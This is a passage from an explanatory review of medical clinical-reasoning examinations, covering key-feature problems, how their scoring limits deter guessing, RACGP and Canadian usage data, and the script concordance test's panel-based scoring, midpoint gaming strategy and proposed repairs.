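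| Choices on the third question | Marks out of 4 |
|---|---|
| The four correct measures | 4 |
| Three correct measures and a colonoscopy | 3 |
| Three correct measures and strict isolation | 0 |
| The four correct measures and a colonoscopy | 0 |
| All ten measures | 0 |

Candidates who tick nearly every option, the best strategy in the invented case of the man vomiting blood, get no credit in a key-feature examination. Even one unnecessary answer loses marks if it takes the candidate over the limit, so candidates have to decide which steps matter most.

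### How well a limit on answers prevents gaming

The limit stops candidates from listing everything, but they can still guess within it. Much of the protection against guessing comes from the penalty for choosing either of the two bad measures. Without the penalty, a candidate who chose four of the ten measures at random would average 1.6 out of 4. With it, two such guesses in three would score zero, and the average would fall to about 0.7.

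A limit on the number of answers also has to be tight. The question about immediate problems allows three answers but credits only one, so a candidate can list dehydration and two other guesses without losing credit.

A second worked example, from the Canadian guidelines, has a different weakness. A woman who is 31 weeks pregnant has painless vaginal bleeding, and the likely cause is placenta praevia, in which the placenta lies over or near the cervix. The case has four key features, each worth a quarter of the score:

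- naming placenta praevia as the leading diagnosis
- avoiding a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding
- not sending the woman home
- ordering a pelvic ultrasound

A candidate who names the wrong diagnosis and orders only a blood count still gets half marks, for avoiding two dangerous actions. Giving credit for avoiding actions lets candidates score by doing very little. The last three key features share a 16-option menu, and anyone who selects more than six options scores zero on all three. But the question's instructions are to select as many options as are appropriate, with no mention of this limit.

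The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), which certifies family doctors, now uses a gentler rule in its Key Feature Problem examination. According to its *General exam delivery information*, examiners mark every answer a candidate selects but deduct 0.35% of the whole paper for each answer over the limit. The paper has 70 questions, each worth 1.43%. One of the *Sample KFP questions* describes a man with scrotal pain and asks for four of 15 options. A candidate who ticked all 15 would earn the full 1.43% but lose 3.85% for the 11 extra answers.

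The gentler rule still defeats indiscriminate ticking, but it sometimes makes one extra answer worthwhile. In a question with $k$ correct answers, each is worth $1.43/k$ per cent of the paper. An extra answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore pays when

$$p \cdot \frac{1.43}{k} > 0.35.$$

$p$ has to be above 98% when there are four correct answers, but 49% is enough when there are two. A candidate who knows that two of three options are right, but not which two, should therefore tick all three. Under the original rule, ticking all three would have scored zero.

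Candidates who wrote their answers instead of choosing from a menu could also put several on one line. The RACGP's *Exam report 2025.1 KFP* (2025) calls this "overcoding" and lists it as a common error. A limit on the number of answers works only if examiners can tell where one answer ends and the next begins, which is easier with a menu.

### Evidence that the scores mean something

Farmer and Page report that the format can reach a reliability of 0.8 in four hours of testing. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the American Board of Internal Medicine's patient management problems would have needed roughly seven to nine hours to reach 0.8, and its 1980 multiple-choice questions about two and a half. The comparison is rough because the candidates and examinations differed, but it suggests that key-feature problems avoided much of the extra testing time that the long problems required.

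Shorter examinations are much less reliable. *Validity Evidence for a Brief Online Key Features Examination* (Lang, Berman and colleagues, 2019) analyses results from 515 consenting third-year students at eight US medical schools, who each took one of four versions of a 75-minute test. Reliability ranged from 0.36 to 0.52. Most of the variation in scores came from students doing well on some cases and badly on others. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a four-hour test would have a reliability between 0.64 and 0.78, close to Farmer and Page's figure.

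Examiners also need to know whether the writing committee chose the right key features. Bordage, Brailovsky and colleagues (1995) asked 99 physicians to review 59 problems from the Canadian examination, and the physicians largely agreed with the committee. This supports the content of the scoring key, but it doesn't show what candidates were thinking when they answered.

*Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* (2023) summarises the evidence about later practice. Tamblyn and colleagues found that scores on high-stakes examinations with key-feature cases were related to complaints to medical regulators and to whether patients kept taking their blood pressure medicine. These are much better criteria than a supervisor's rating, because they concern what happened to patients. But a score can be related to complaints just because it reflects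 medical knowledge. To justify the extra examination time, the key-feature score would have to predict complaints better than a multiple-choice score alone.

Bordage and Page also reviewed the evidence in 2018. Their review, like an earlier one by other researchers, supported using key-feature scores to measure clinical decision-making. They knew the research well, but they had invented the format they were assessing.

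### The same principle with simulated patients

Medical schools also test students with actors who play patients. After each consultation, the actor completes a checklist of what the student asked and examined. A long checklist rewards thoroughness, as patient management problems did.

In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (2014), Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues tested a shorter kind of checklist. Staff at four medical schools in the Chicago area wrote six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians then picked the items that would help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses. The researchers compared the two kinds using 155 final-year students' results.

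| | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors' recording (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalisability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination, which is how well an item separates students with high total scores from those with low ones, improved by half even though the short checklist had fewer items. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so these items add variation unrelated to reasoning. In Messick's terms, this is an irrelevant influence on the score.

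Generalisability, the closest estimate of how far a student's score would repeat with other cases, hardly changed. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising it to 0.8 would take about 21 cases with the short checklist and 24 with the long one. Better items made each consultation's score more accurate, but six consultations were still too few. The comparison also can't show whether students who knew that only the discriminating items counted would examine patients more thoughtfully or just memorise a shorter list.

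### Menus and cueing

Menus bring back the cueing that affected patient management problems. Farmer and Page say a menu needs at least four or five wrong options for every right one to reduce this cueing. The third question in their own diarrhoea problem has only six wrong measures for four right ones. The RACGP's current sample questions have about three wrong options for each right one.

Later questions can also give away earlier answers. In the diarrhoea problem, the treatment menu includes several intravenous fluids, a strong hint for anyone who hasn't yet noticed that the woman is dehydrated. A computer can prevent this by not letting candidates go back.

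The defenders responded to cueing mainly by having candidates write their answers. Farmer and Page cite Canadian and Australian data suggesting that written answers are better for identifying weak candidates, who matter most in a licensing examination. The drawback is that people have to mark written answers.

### Whether the problems test more than knowledge

Like patient management problems, key-feature problems may mostly repeat what multiple-choice questions measure. Lang and colleagues found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.47 with a standard knowledge examination, but scores on their short test contained a lot of random error. If the knowledge examination had a reliability of 0.8 and the key-feature test 0.45, the correlations corrected for this error would be about 0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

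The Australian results are less favourable to the format. In early 2025, 717 candidates sat both the Key Feature Problem examination and the RACGP's multiple-choice knowledge test. Of these, 648 (90%) either passed both or failed both. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 68% of cases.

Some of the remaining disagreement must be random error. The key-feature paper had a reliability of 0.87, and the knowledge test had one of 0.91 a year later, according to the RACGP's *Exam report 2026.1 AKT* (2026). If scores follow a bell curve and the two papers measure the same ability, reliabilities like these would still lead about one candidate in ten to pass one paper and fail the other, which is almost exactly what happened. The 39 candidates who passed the knowledge test but failed the key-feature paper may therefore have failed by chance rather than because they made poor decisions.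 A study using full scores could still find a difference that pass and fail results don't show.

Defenders reply that applying knowledge is a different skill from recalling it. The Canadian guidelines contrast listing the signs of delirium tremens, a severe form of alcohol withdrawal, with recognising it in a particular patient. According to *Constructing validity evidence*, the review by Bordage and Page includes studies suggesting that key-feature cases draw on more elaborate thinking than simple recall. But the distinction can be slight, according to the guidelines. A problem about a prolonged seizure may depend on knowing a single fact, the right dose of diazepam.

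De Champlain (2015) used factor analysis to find which cases' scores tended to rise and fall together across candidates. In the 2010 Canadian examination, models that grouped cases by medical discipline or by the patient's age fitted well, and De Champlain concluded that knowledge of broad disciplines best explained performance. This is consistent with the format's design. Its designers assumed that doctors' skills differ from problem to problem, which is why they wanted so many cases. The finding would be a problem if they had claimed to measure a general skill of decision-making, but they didn't.

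### Decisions without the reasoning behind them

A key-feature score records what a candidate decided but not why. The two trainees who diagnosed pulmonary embolism, one from the evidence and the other out of habit, would both get the mark.

Examiners sometimes can't tell why candidates answered wrongly. The RACGP's *Exam report 2026.1 KFP* (2026) describes a question about a 28-year-old woman with bloody diarrhoea. Candidates had to recognise inflammatory bowel disease and choose four points in her history that would support the diagnosis. Many chose points that fitted coeliac disease or irritable bowel syndrome. The examiners suggested that these candidates had either made the wrong diagnosis or misread the question. Both mistakes receive the same score, although a teacher would respond to them differently.

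A mark can also fail to show that a candidate had a defensible argument. Another question concerned a man with an inflamed big toe joint, probably caused by gout. The examiners counted it as an error to start allopurinol, a long-term treatment, before confirming the diagnosis, although they acknowledged that guidelines support starting it during an attack. Some candidates may have weighed the evidence and judged the diagnosis secure enough, while others may never have considered confirming it.

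The best defence of crediting only decisions is that examiners don't have to see the reasoning if they test enough decisions. A trainee who suspects a clot in every breathless patient will fail the case in which the patient has heart failure. Case writers can also design cases in which a habitual response is wrong. In one of the 2026 Australian questions, a man having a heart attack was taking a drug for erectile dysfunction. Most candidates correctly gave aspirin and called an ambulance, but many also gave nitrate spray, a common treatment that could have dangerously lowered his blood pressure. A candidate who took the erectile dysfunction drug into account would have avoided the spray.

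This defence works only for faults that the chosen cases expose. It also does little to help the candidate and the teacher find the cause of a wrong decision. Still, examiners can agree on an answer key for decisions more easily than on the best way to reach them, and they don't have to judge whether a written explanation is honest.

### Where examiners use the format in 2026

The Medical Council of Canada has dropped key-feature cases from its main qualifying examination. In *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023), the council announced that it would remove the 38-case decision-making component starting in April 2025. It wanted a shorter examination, a better experience for candidates and faster results. Its *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024) described the new format as 230 multiple-choice questions, in an appointment of six and a half hours instead of nine.

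The council said that validity and reliability would stay the same because multiple-choice questions would continue to assess decision-making. That may be true, given how much the two kinds of test overlap, but neither announcement included supporting data. The council had adopted key-feature cases in 1992 partly to avoid relying on multiple-choice questions alone.

The Medical Council of Canada still planned to use short-menu questions, mixed with multiple-choice ones, in one of its smaller examinations, a test of treatment decisions (*Changes to the TDM Examination in 2026*, 2025). Most programmes that assess internationally trained doctors use this test to select candidates.

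The RACGP still uses the Key Feature Problem examination. Its handbook, revised in July 2026, describes 70 unrelated questions in which candidates select several answers. Until early 2025 the exam had 26 scenarios with three or four questions each, some needing written answers, as AusDoc's *RACGP reveals first exam pass rates of revamped KFP without short-answer questions* reported. Wisbey (2024), in *Key Feature Problem exam changes on the way*, gives the reasons for the change: candidates had asked for it, they would no longer have to worry about handwriting or phrasing, and results would arrive sooner. The college said it would keep testing the same content to the same standard.

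The college's reports, including the RACGP's *Exam report 2025.2 KFP* (2025), allow a comparison of the two versions.

| Sitting | Format | Candidates | Reliability | Same result as on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025.1 | 26 cases, several questions each | 900 | 0.87 | 90% |
| 2025.2 | 70 cases, one question each | 1,160 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 2026.1 | 70 cases, one question each | 1,127 | 0.71 | 91% |

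The scores became less reliable, even though adding cases should have made them more so. The typical random error in a candidate's score rose from about 2.8 percentage points to just over 4. The new questions may be less informative. *Constructing validity evidence* recommends several features for reliable key-feature examinations, including written answers alongside menus and two or three key features per case, and the new format has neither. The old reliability figure may also have been too high. If the college calculated it from separate questions rather than whole cases, a candidate who misread one scenario could have lost marks on three or four related questions, and those linked losses would have looked like consistency.

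## The script concordance test: how it is scored and how the scoring can be beaten

Key-feature examinations score whole decisions. The script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues at the University of Montreal described in the late 1990s, scores smaller judgments about how one new finding should change a doctor's opinion of a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. Examiners give the questions to a *reference panel* of experienced clinicians, rather than deciding the right answers themselves, and score candidates by how closely they agree with the panel.

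### Illness scripts and three-part questions

The theory behind the test comes from cognitive psychology. An *illness script* is a doctor's organised knowledge of a disease, including who tends to get it, which symptoms they have and how typical each symptom is. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, including Charlin, 2013) gives the example of a young woman with a headache on the left side. Her case activates the doctor's migraine script, so the doctor expects nausea and sensitivity to light. If she also has a fever and a stiff neck, the meningitis script becomes active too, and the doctor has to weigh the two against each other.

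This theory fits content specificity. Doctors build scripts for particular diseases from the patients they see, so the same doctor can have a detailed script for migraine and a sparse one for vertigo. A test of scripts needs many cases, but it doesn't assume a general problem-solving skill.

Each case is short and deliberately incomplete. In the guide's example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two weeks of intermittent vertigo. She feels well between attacks. Three questions follow, each giving a hypothesis and a new finding.

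| If you were thinking of | And then you find |
|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (spinning spells set off by head movements) | Episodes of vertigo last 30 minutes |
| Transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain) | History of hypertension |
| Ménière's disease (an inner-ear disorder) | Recent surgical removal of a skin lesion |

For each question, the candidate marks how the finding affects the diagnosis on a scale from −2 to +2. A score of 0 means the finding makes no difference, +1 means it makes the diagnosis more likely, and +2 means it makes the diagnosis certain or nearly so. A score of −1 means the finding makes the diagnosis less likely, and −2 means it rules the diagnosis out or nearly so. Candidates must treat each question independently, so they should ignore the 30-minute attacks when they consider Ménière's disease. In other cases,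 candidates judge in the same way whether a finding makes a test more useful or a treatment more appropriate.

The label "more likely" describes a change of opinion, while "certain" describes the resulting opinion, so a candidate who was already confident of the diagnosis could justify either +1 or +2 for a mildly supportive finding. *Tests de Concordance de Script (TCS)* (De Prost, 2025), a set of slides for a medical faculty near Paris, avoids this problem in its practice questions by labelling the ends of the scale "much less likely" and "much more likely".

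### Credit for agreeing with the panel

Panel members answer the questions independently, under the same time limit as the candidates. The answer that most of them choose is the *modal answer*, and it earns the full mark. Every other answer earns credit in proportion to its votes. If $n_a$ panel members choose answer $a$, then

$$\text{credit}(a) = \frac{n_a}{n_{\text{modal}}},$$

where $n_{\text{modal}}$ is the number who chose the modal answer. Testing specialists call this *aggregate scoring*. Lubarsky and colleagues work through the first vertigo question with a panel of 15.

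| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members who chose it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 8/8 = 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

A candidate's score for the whole test is the sum of these credits, as a percentage of the maximum.

Lubarsky and colleagues made up the votes to show the arithmetic, and a real panel would probably have answered differently. Attacks of benign paroxysmal positional vertigo usually last less than a minute, so 30-minute attacks make that diagnosis less likely. If a panel gets this wrong, the scoring method can't detect the mistake, because it treats whatever most of the panel chose as the best answer.

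### The makers' case

The test's main attraction is that it gives credit for legitimate disagreement. Experienced doctors often interpret the same finding differently, which had made it hard to write a fixed answer key for patient management problems. Aggregate scoring turns that variation into partial credit. The guide recommends some disagreement. If the whole panel agrees, the question works like an ordinary multiple-choice item, and if the answers scatter across the scale, the question is probably too ambiguous. The best questions produce answers that cluster around one option.

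Scores also rise with training. *A Psychometric Evaluation of Script Concordance Tests for Measuring Clinical Reasoning*, a thesis that analysed 522 sets of scores from one test and 1,040 from another, found that students scored higher in their fourth year than in their second. Experienced emergency physicians, trainees and final-year students also differed at every level of difficulty. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in German-speaking countries, cites a finding by Brailovsky and colleagues that scores predicted later performance in oral examinations. As with patient management problems, though, a plain test of knowledge might show the same patterns.

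The test is also quick. According to the guide, about 25 cases with three questions each give a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80 and take candidates 60 to 90 minutes. Key-feature problems take about four hours to reach 0.8. Panels are fairly easy to recruit, since members don't have to prepare and tend to find the cases interesting.

The test's makers acknowledge that it covers only one part of clinical reasoning, the interpretation of data. Lubarsky and colleagues call it "in a sense, misleading" to say that the test evaluates clinical reasoning. The question supplies both the hypothesis and the finding, so candidates don't have to think of a diagnosis or decide what to ask. This is a large omission, given how much the content of students' hypotheses mattered in the McMaster studies.

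Even for that one step, the examiner sees only a number between −2 and +2. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, infer that close agreement with the panel reflects the best use of the information. That inference holds only if the panel has good reasons for its answers and candidates have no easier way to match those answers.

### Contradictory answers that both earn credit

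Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reviewed published studies and reanalysed the results of one test, then challenged the method in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013). Bordage also co-invented the rival key-feature format.

They argued that aggregate scoring makes the key logically inconsistent. Three questions from a French presentation, *La Banque Nationale de Test de Concordance de Script (BNTCS)* (Roche and Michel, 2024), illustrate this. The questions concern a 68-year-old man who gets up four times a night to urinate. The presentation gives these keys, each based on 15 panel members.

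| Hypothesis and finding | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection; no burning when he urinates | 0.62 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Prostate cancer; no relative has had it | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Benign enlargement of the prostate; visible blood in the urine | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |

On the last question, candidates get the full mark whether they think the blood makes benign enlargement less likely or more likely. Disagreement among the panel also raises the average score from guessing. An answer with two votes scores 0.5 here, because no answer has more than four, but it would score only 0.25 if the most popular answer had eight. Someone who picked at random would average 0.75 on this question, twice as much as on the first.

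The prostate cancer key has a different oddity, which is that it scores a more extreme mistake higher than a milder one. Saying that the absence of affected relatives makes cancer more likely earns nothing, but saying that it makes cancer almost certain earns 0.14, because one panel member chose +2.

Roche and Michel's own rules would remove both questions. They advise deleting a question if the panel's answers don't cluster, or if one answer lies far from the rest in a panel of 15 or fewer. But a milder contradiction remains in questions that pass these checks. In the vertigo example, a candidate earns 0.25 for saying that the finding makes no difference and 0.625 for saying that it almost settles the diagnosis.

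The test's makers accept this because they think both answers can be reasonable. Critics can reply that some panel members may have made a mistake or used the scale differently from their colleagues. Counting votes can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have since tried to do so by collecting written reasons, as Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) did in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*.

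The guide cites a study by Gagnon and colleagues in which removing stray answers made no significant difference to reliability when the panel had more than 15 members. This shows that candidates' scores were about as consistent without the stray answers, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers were right.

### Scores that depend on the panel

Most reliability figures for the script concordance test come from coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently candidates perform across the questions in one sitting, scored with one key. Alpha doesn't measure how much the scores would change if another panel set the key or if the candidates sat the test again. Lineberry and colleagues found that reliability studies had generally ignored these sources of error, and they called the claims of acceptable reliability premature.

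The scoring key can change depending on which clinicians happen to be on the panel. Suppose the votes in the vertigo example reflect the views of experienced clinicians in general, so that 8 in 15 favour +1 and 5 in 15 favour +2. If examiners picked another 15 at random, +2 would still get more votes than +1 about one time in six. Candidates who chose +2 would then receive the full mark, and those who chose +1 would get only part of it.

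Over 75 questions, many such changes would cancel out. The makers recommend at least 15 panel members for a high-stakes test, and found little benefit in going beyond 20. Roche and Michel, citing earlier studies, report that the panel members' training, status, experience and specialty have little effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but a good alpha doesn't replace the missing comparisons between panels.

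The way test makers choose questions can also inflate alpha. According to the guide, they discard a quarter of the questions on average after seeing the answers, partly because some don't correlate with the total score. If they then calculate alpha from the same candidates' answers, it will tend to be higher than it would be with new candidates.

A high alpha doesn't prove that the questions measure a single ability, either. The thesis on script concordance scores found no single common factor behind the answers in either of its two tests. Under all six scoring methods, the factors explained only a small part of the variation.

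### Why the middle of the scale pays

Lineberry and colleagues also found that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers in the middle. They attributed this to the rules for choosing questions, combined with a statistical effect of the format.

A likely explanation is that test makers prefer questions that divide the panel a little. Panels probably agree most when a finding settles the matter and everyone answers −2 or +2, and test makers discard those questions. When the panel's answers cluster around +1, some fall on 0 and others on +2, and when they cluster around −1, some fall on 0 and others on −2. An answer of 0 therefore earns partial credit on questions that lean either way, while an answer at either end earns it only on questions that lean toward that end.

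Three invented questions, each answered by 15 panel members, show the effect. The first uses the vertigo votes. The second reverses their direction, with 2 votes for 0, 8 for −1 and 5 for −2. In the third, the finding is mostly irrelevant, and the panel gives 3 votes to −1, 9 to 0 and 3 to +1.

| Credit for each answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supports the hypothesis | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
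| Finding counts against it | 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding is neutral | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.21** | **0.44** | **0.50** | **0.44** | **0.21** |

A candidate who always answers 0 earns 50% without reading the cases. Another candidate correctly sees which way the first two findings point, but always uses the ends of the scale and answers +2 on the neutral question. This candidate earns

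$$\frac{0.625 + 0.625 + 0}{3} = 42\%.$$

A third candidate earns 78%. This candidate agrees with the second about the direction of every finding and makes the same mistake on the neutral question, but never chooses an answer beyond −1 or +1.

The last two candidates differ only in how strongly they express themselves. The difference could be due to *response style*, a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question. Some people readily choose the ends of a scale, and others avoid them. In Messick's terms, response style would be an irrelevant influence on the score.

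The second candidate may really be overconfident, which is a fault in a doctor. If the panel thinks that a finding makes a diagnosis only somewhat more likely, a candidate who treats it as conclusive might stop investigating too soon. That is a reasonable argument for giving less credit, but the test can't distinguish an overconfident candidate from one who just reads "+2" more loosely. It also doesn't justify giving more marks to someone who hasn't read the cases.

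Lineberry and colleagues found the same problem when they reanalysed real scores from a test. A candidate who chose the midpoint every time would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended. Candidates could also have raised their scores greatly by never choosing −2 or +2. The researchers concluded that they couldn't recommend aggregate scoring.

### The dispute and a second look at the evidence

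Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2014) continued the criticism in a letter titled *Script concordance tests: strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence*. Four years later, three of those who wrote the guide and two colleagues examined the midpoint strategy themselves.

Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, objected that the earlier result came from a single test with an eight-member panel, well below the recommended size. They took three published tests, each with a panel of at least 15, and calculated what a candidate would have scored by always answering 0 or by guessing at random.

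| | Radiation oncology | Neurology | General surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 42 | 16 | 21 |
| Questions with 0 as the modal answer | 24% | 29% | 27% |
| Average score of real candidates | 59.3% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Score for always answering 0 | 52.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Standard deviations below the average | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Score for random guessing, five-point scale | 35.8% | 35.9% | 42.6% |
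| Score for random guessing, three-point scale | 43.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |

Unlike in 2013, the strategy did not beat the average candidate on any of the tests, so Lineberry and colleagues' most striking result may have depended on their small panel or their particular test. But it still earned more than half the marks on all three tests, and in radiation oncology it slightly outscored the average medical student, who got 51.6%.

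The strategy would often have been enough to pass, too. A common pass mark is two standard deviations below the average score, and the strategy cleared it in radiation oncology and neurology. Lubarsky and colleagues, who had helped to promote the test, concluded that the strategy was a significant threat to its validity.

They found no sign that real candidates were using it. Students, trainees and panel members all chose 0 for about a quarter of their answers. This finding is less reassuring for a competitive examination, where candidates have a strong reason to study the scoring rules and may take commercial courses that explain them.

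### Repairs

Most proposed repairs change the mix of questions, the scale or the scoring rule. The three invented questions show that a repair can help with one problem but leave another unchanged or make it worse.

| Candidate | Original test | Neutral question replaced | Three-point scale | Credit for the modal answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 50% | 20% | 44% | 33% |
| Right on both directions, uses the ends | 42% | 75% | 78% | 0% |
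| Right on both directions, avoids the ends | 78% | 85% | 78% | 67% |

The first fix is to balance the questions, as Wan, Tor and Hudson proposed in 2018. The second column shows the scores after the neutral question is replaced with one whose finding nearly rules out the hypothesis (9 panel members chose −2, 5 chose −1 and 1 chose 0). A candidate who always answers 0 now scores only 20%. The candidate who uses the ends of the scale scores much higher than before, partly because the test no longer includes the finding that this candidate misjudged.

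Lubarsky and colleagues tried a version of this on the radiation oncology test, removing, one at a time, the questions whose modal answer was 0. Once such questions made up less than 7% of the test, the midpoint strategy's score fell more than two standard deviations below the average. Alpha declined only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also cite See, Tan and Lim, who removed the advantage of avoiding the ends of the scale by making −2 or +2 the modal answer on half the questions.

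Doctors need to recognise findings that don't matter, but a balanced test has hardly any neutral questions, so it can't measure this skill. Candidates who know about the balancing can also exploit it, since they can usually rule out 0. If the examiners include too many extreme questions, they will penalise cautious candidates instead of bold ones.

Another repair is to shorten the scale to three points, "less likely", "no change" and "more likely", which the DACH review reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommend. On the invented test, this combines the votes for +1 and +2. That solves the response-style problem, because the candidate who uses the ends of the scale now scores the same as the one who avoids them. However, always answering 0 still earns 44%.

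A shorter scale also raises the score a candidate can get by guessing at random, and Lubarsky and colleagues preferred five points for that reason. Their comparison probably overstates the problem, because they seem to have compared three-point guesses with real candidates' five-point scores, and real candidates would also have scored higher on a shorter scale. The evidence on reliability is mixed. In 2005, Bland, Kreiter and Gordon found few differences among five scoring methods, while the thesis found that three-point methods were less reliable but still separated levels of training.

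Examiners could also drop partial credit and reward only the modal answer. This removes the contradictions from the key, unless two answers tie, but it gives no credit to the invented candidate who got both directions right and overstated them. It also stops crediting legitimate disagreement. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, note that the competing methods reflect different interpretations of what the test measures. An examiner has a reason to keep the five-point scale only if they think the skill includes judging the strength of evidence as well as its direction.

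A different pass mark could stop the midpoint strategy without changing the questions, but it wouldn't make the examination fairer. The 2013 guide mentions a method that assumes a borderline candidate rules out every answer that no panel member chose and guesses among the rest. On the original invented test, such a candidate would average 60%. If that were the pass mark, a candidate who always answered 0 would fail, but so would one who got both directions right and chose the ends of the scale.

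### Use in the French national examination

In 2013, Lineberry and colleagues responded to reviews suggesting that the test might soon be suitable for high-stakes examinations. In 2024, France introduced it into the national computer-based examination that medical students sit before specialist training. Their results help decide which training posts they get.

The Centre National de Gestion (CNG), the public agency that runs the examination, delayed the format by a year, according to its *Règles générales de notation* (2023). The 2024 *Règles* then adopted the five-point scale and aggregate scoring. In their worked example, 13 of 20 panel members choose −1, 5 choose 0 and 2 choose −2, so a student who always answers 0 would get 5/13 of a mark, or 0.38, for that question.

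The official guide for the October 2025 session, Vicente and Etienne's *Mémento du candidat* (2025), quotes the ministerial order that governs the examination, and the order still names script concordance tests among the question types. The October 2026 session presumably included them as well. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Etudes de médecine* (2026) put the number of students due to sit that session at 11,658, and the same newspaper's *Concours de l'internat* (2026) reported that it took place from 12 to 15 October without problems.

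De Prost says script concordance questions are meant to reach 10% of the examination, which would be about 30 of the 270 to 330 questions outside the critical-reading paper. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 30 questions would have a reliability of about 0.55 to 0.6 on their own. That is acceptable for one part of a long examination but too low to support a separate score for reasoning.

The questions affect the examination result, which makes up 60% of the score used to match students to posts, but they don't count towards the 14 out of 20 that students must reach in core knowledge. So a pass mark can't cancel the benefit of the midpoint strategy here, because any marks a student gains from it could improve their position.

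The organisers did prepare for gaming. Roche and Michel advise test makers to keep questions with many 0 answers below 10% and tentatively suggest that more than half should have extreme answers. The 10% limit may be slightly too high, because in the radiation oncology test, a candidate who always answered 0 would have just passed when neutral questions made up 7.8%. How well the French examination resists this strategy depends on the questions it actually uses, so it can't be judged from the written advice alone.

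The national examination has also brought the format into medical schools. By April 2024 the national question bank held 415 validated tests from 33 specialist teaching bodies. De Prost's faculty in Créteil included script concordance tests in its own examinations from 2024–25, and the Université Côte d'Azur (2025) listed them among the formats it was copying from the national examination. Researchers also use the test for smaller purposes, as in the training study *Pain Management in Older Adults*, where 13 geriatricians set the answer key for questions on the five-point scale.

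*The expert panel for Script Concordance Tests* (2024), a French paper, questions whether the panel is an adequate reference standard and points out that the task resembles Bayesian reasoning, in which new evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. Researchers have measured how much more or less common some findings are in patients with a disease than in those without it, and examiners could use those figures to check at least the direction of the panel's answer. Many everyday findings have no such figures, so examiners would still have to rely on the panel for those.

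## What experts and students were thinking when they answered script concordance items

The scoring key of a script concordance test contains numbers but no reasons. If a candidate and most of the panel choose +1, examiners assume that they all interpreted the finding in much the same way. Clarence Kreiter, who co-wrote the 2013 critique, had already questioned this assumption in *The response process validity of a script concordance test item* (2012). He objected that no firm evidence linked what candidates do when they answer to the skill the test was meant to measure, interpreting clinical data.

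Supporters could cite Gagnon and colleagues (2006), who found that people answered faster and more accurately when a finding was typical of the hypothesis. That fits the theory of illness scripts, but response times don't show why someone chose +1 rather than +2.

Kreiter also used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to show that the scale can be ambiguous. Suppose a doctor is already certain of a diagnosis and then learns something irrelevant. The doctor could choose +2 because the diagnosis is certain, or 0 because the finding adds nothing.

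In *Script concordance test item response process*, the test's makers, Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2012), replied by distinguishing probability from typicality. Their guide describes the candidate's task as judging how typical a finding is of the disease script. Sensitivity to light, for example, is typical of migraine but also common in meningitis. Of two candidates who know these facts, one who compares the finding with the migraine script would choose +1, while one who asks whether it favours migraine over meningitis might choose 0. According to Wan and colleagues, the makers suggested asking candidates to think aloud to find out which way they reason.

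### Agreeing about a finding but not about the patient

Kreiter's example depends on the difference between a belief and a change in that belief. Dauchet, Bentegeac and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating script concordance tests (SCTs) through the lens of Bayesian reasoning*, describe the test's questions in these terms. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before the finding} \times \text{likelihood ratio},$$

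where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it.

In an invented case, a man has stomach pain, the proposed action is an urgent endoscopy, and the new finding is a falling blood count. Two doctors agree that a falling count is four times as common in patients with a bleeding ulcer as in those without one. Both would order the endoscopy if they thought the probability of a bleeding ulcer was above 50%. They differ only in how likely they thought a bleeding ulcer was before the new finding.

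| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bleeding ulcer before the finding | 10% | 60% |
| Odds before | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Odds after (multiplied by 4) | 0.44 | 6 |
| Probability after | 31% | 86% |
| Orders the endoscopy? | No | Yes |
| Answer on the scale | +1 | +1 |

Both answers are reasonable, because the finding strengthens the case for endoscopy by the same factor for each doctor. But only Doctor B would send the man for an endoscopy, and would have done so even without the blood count.

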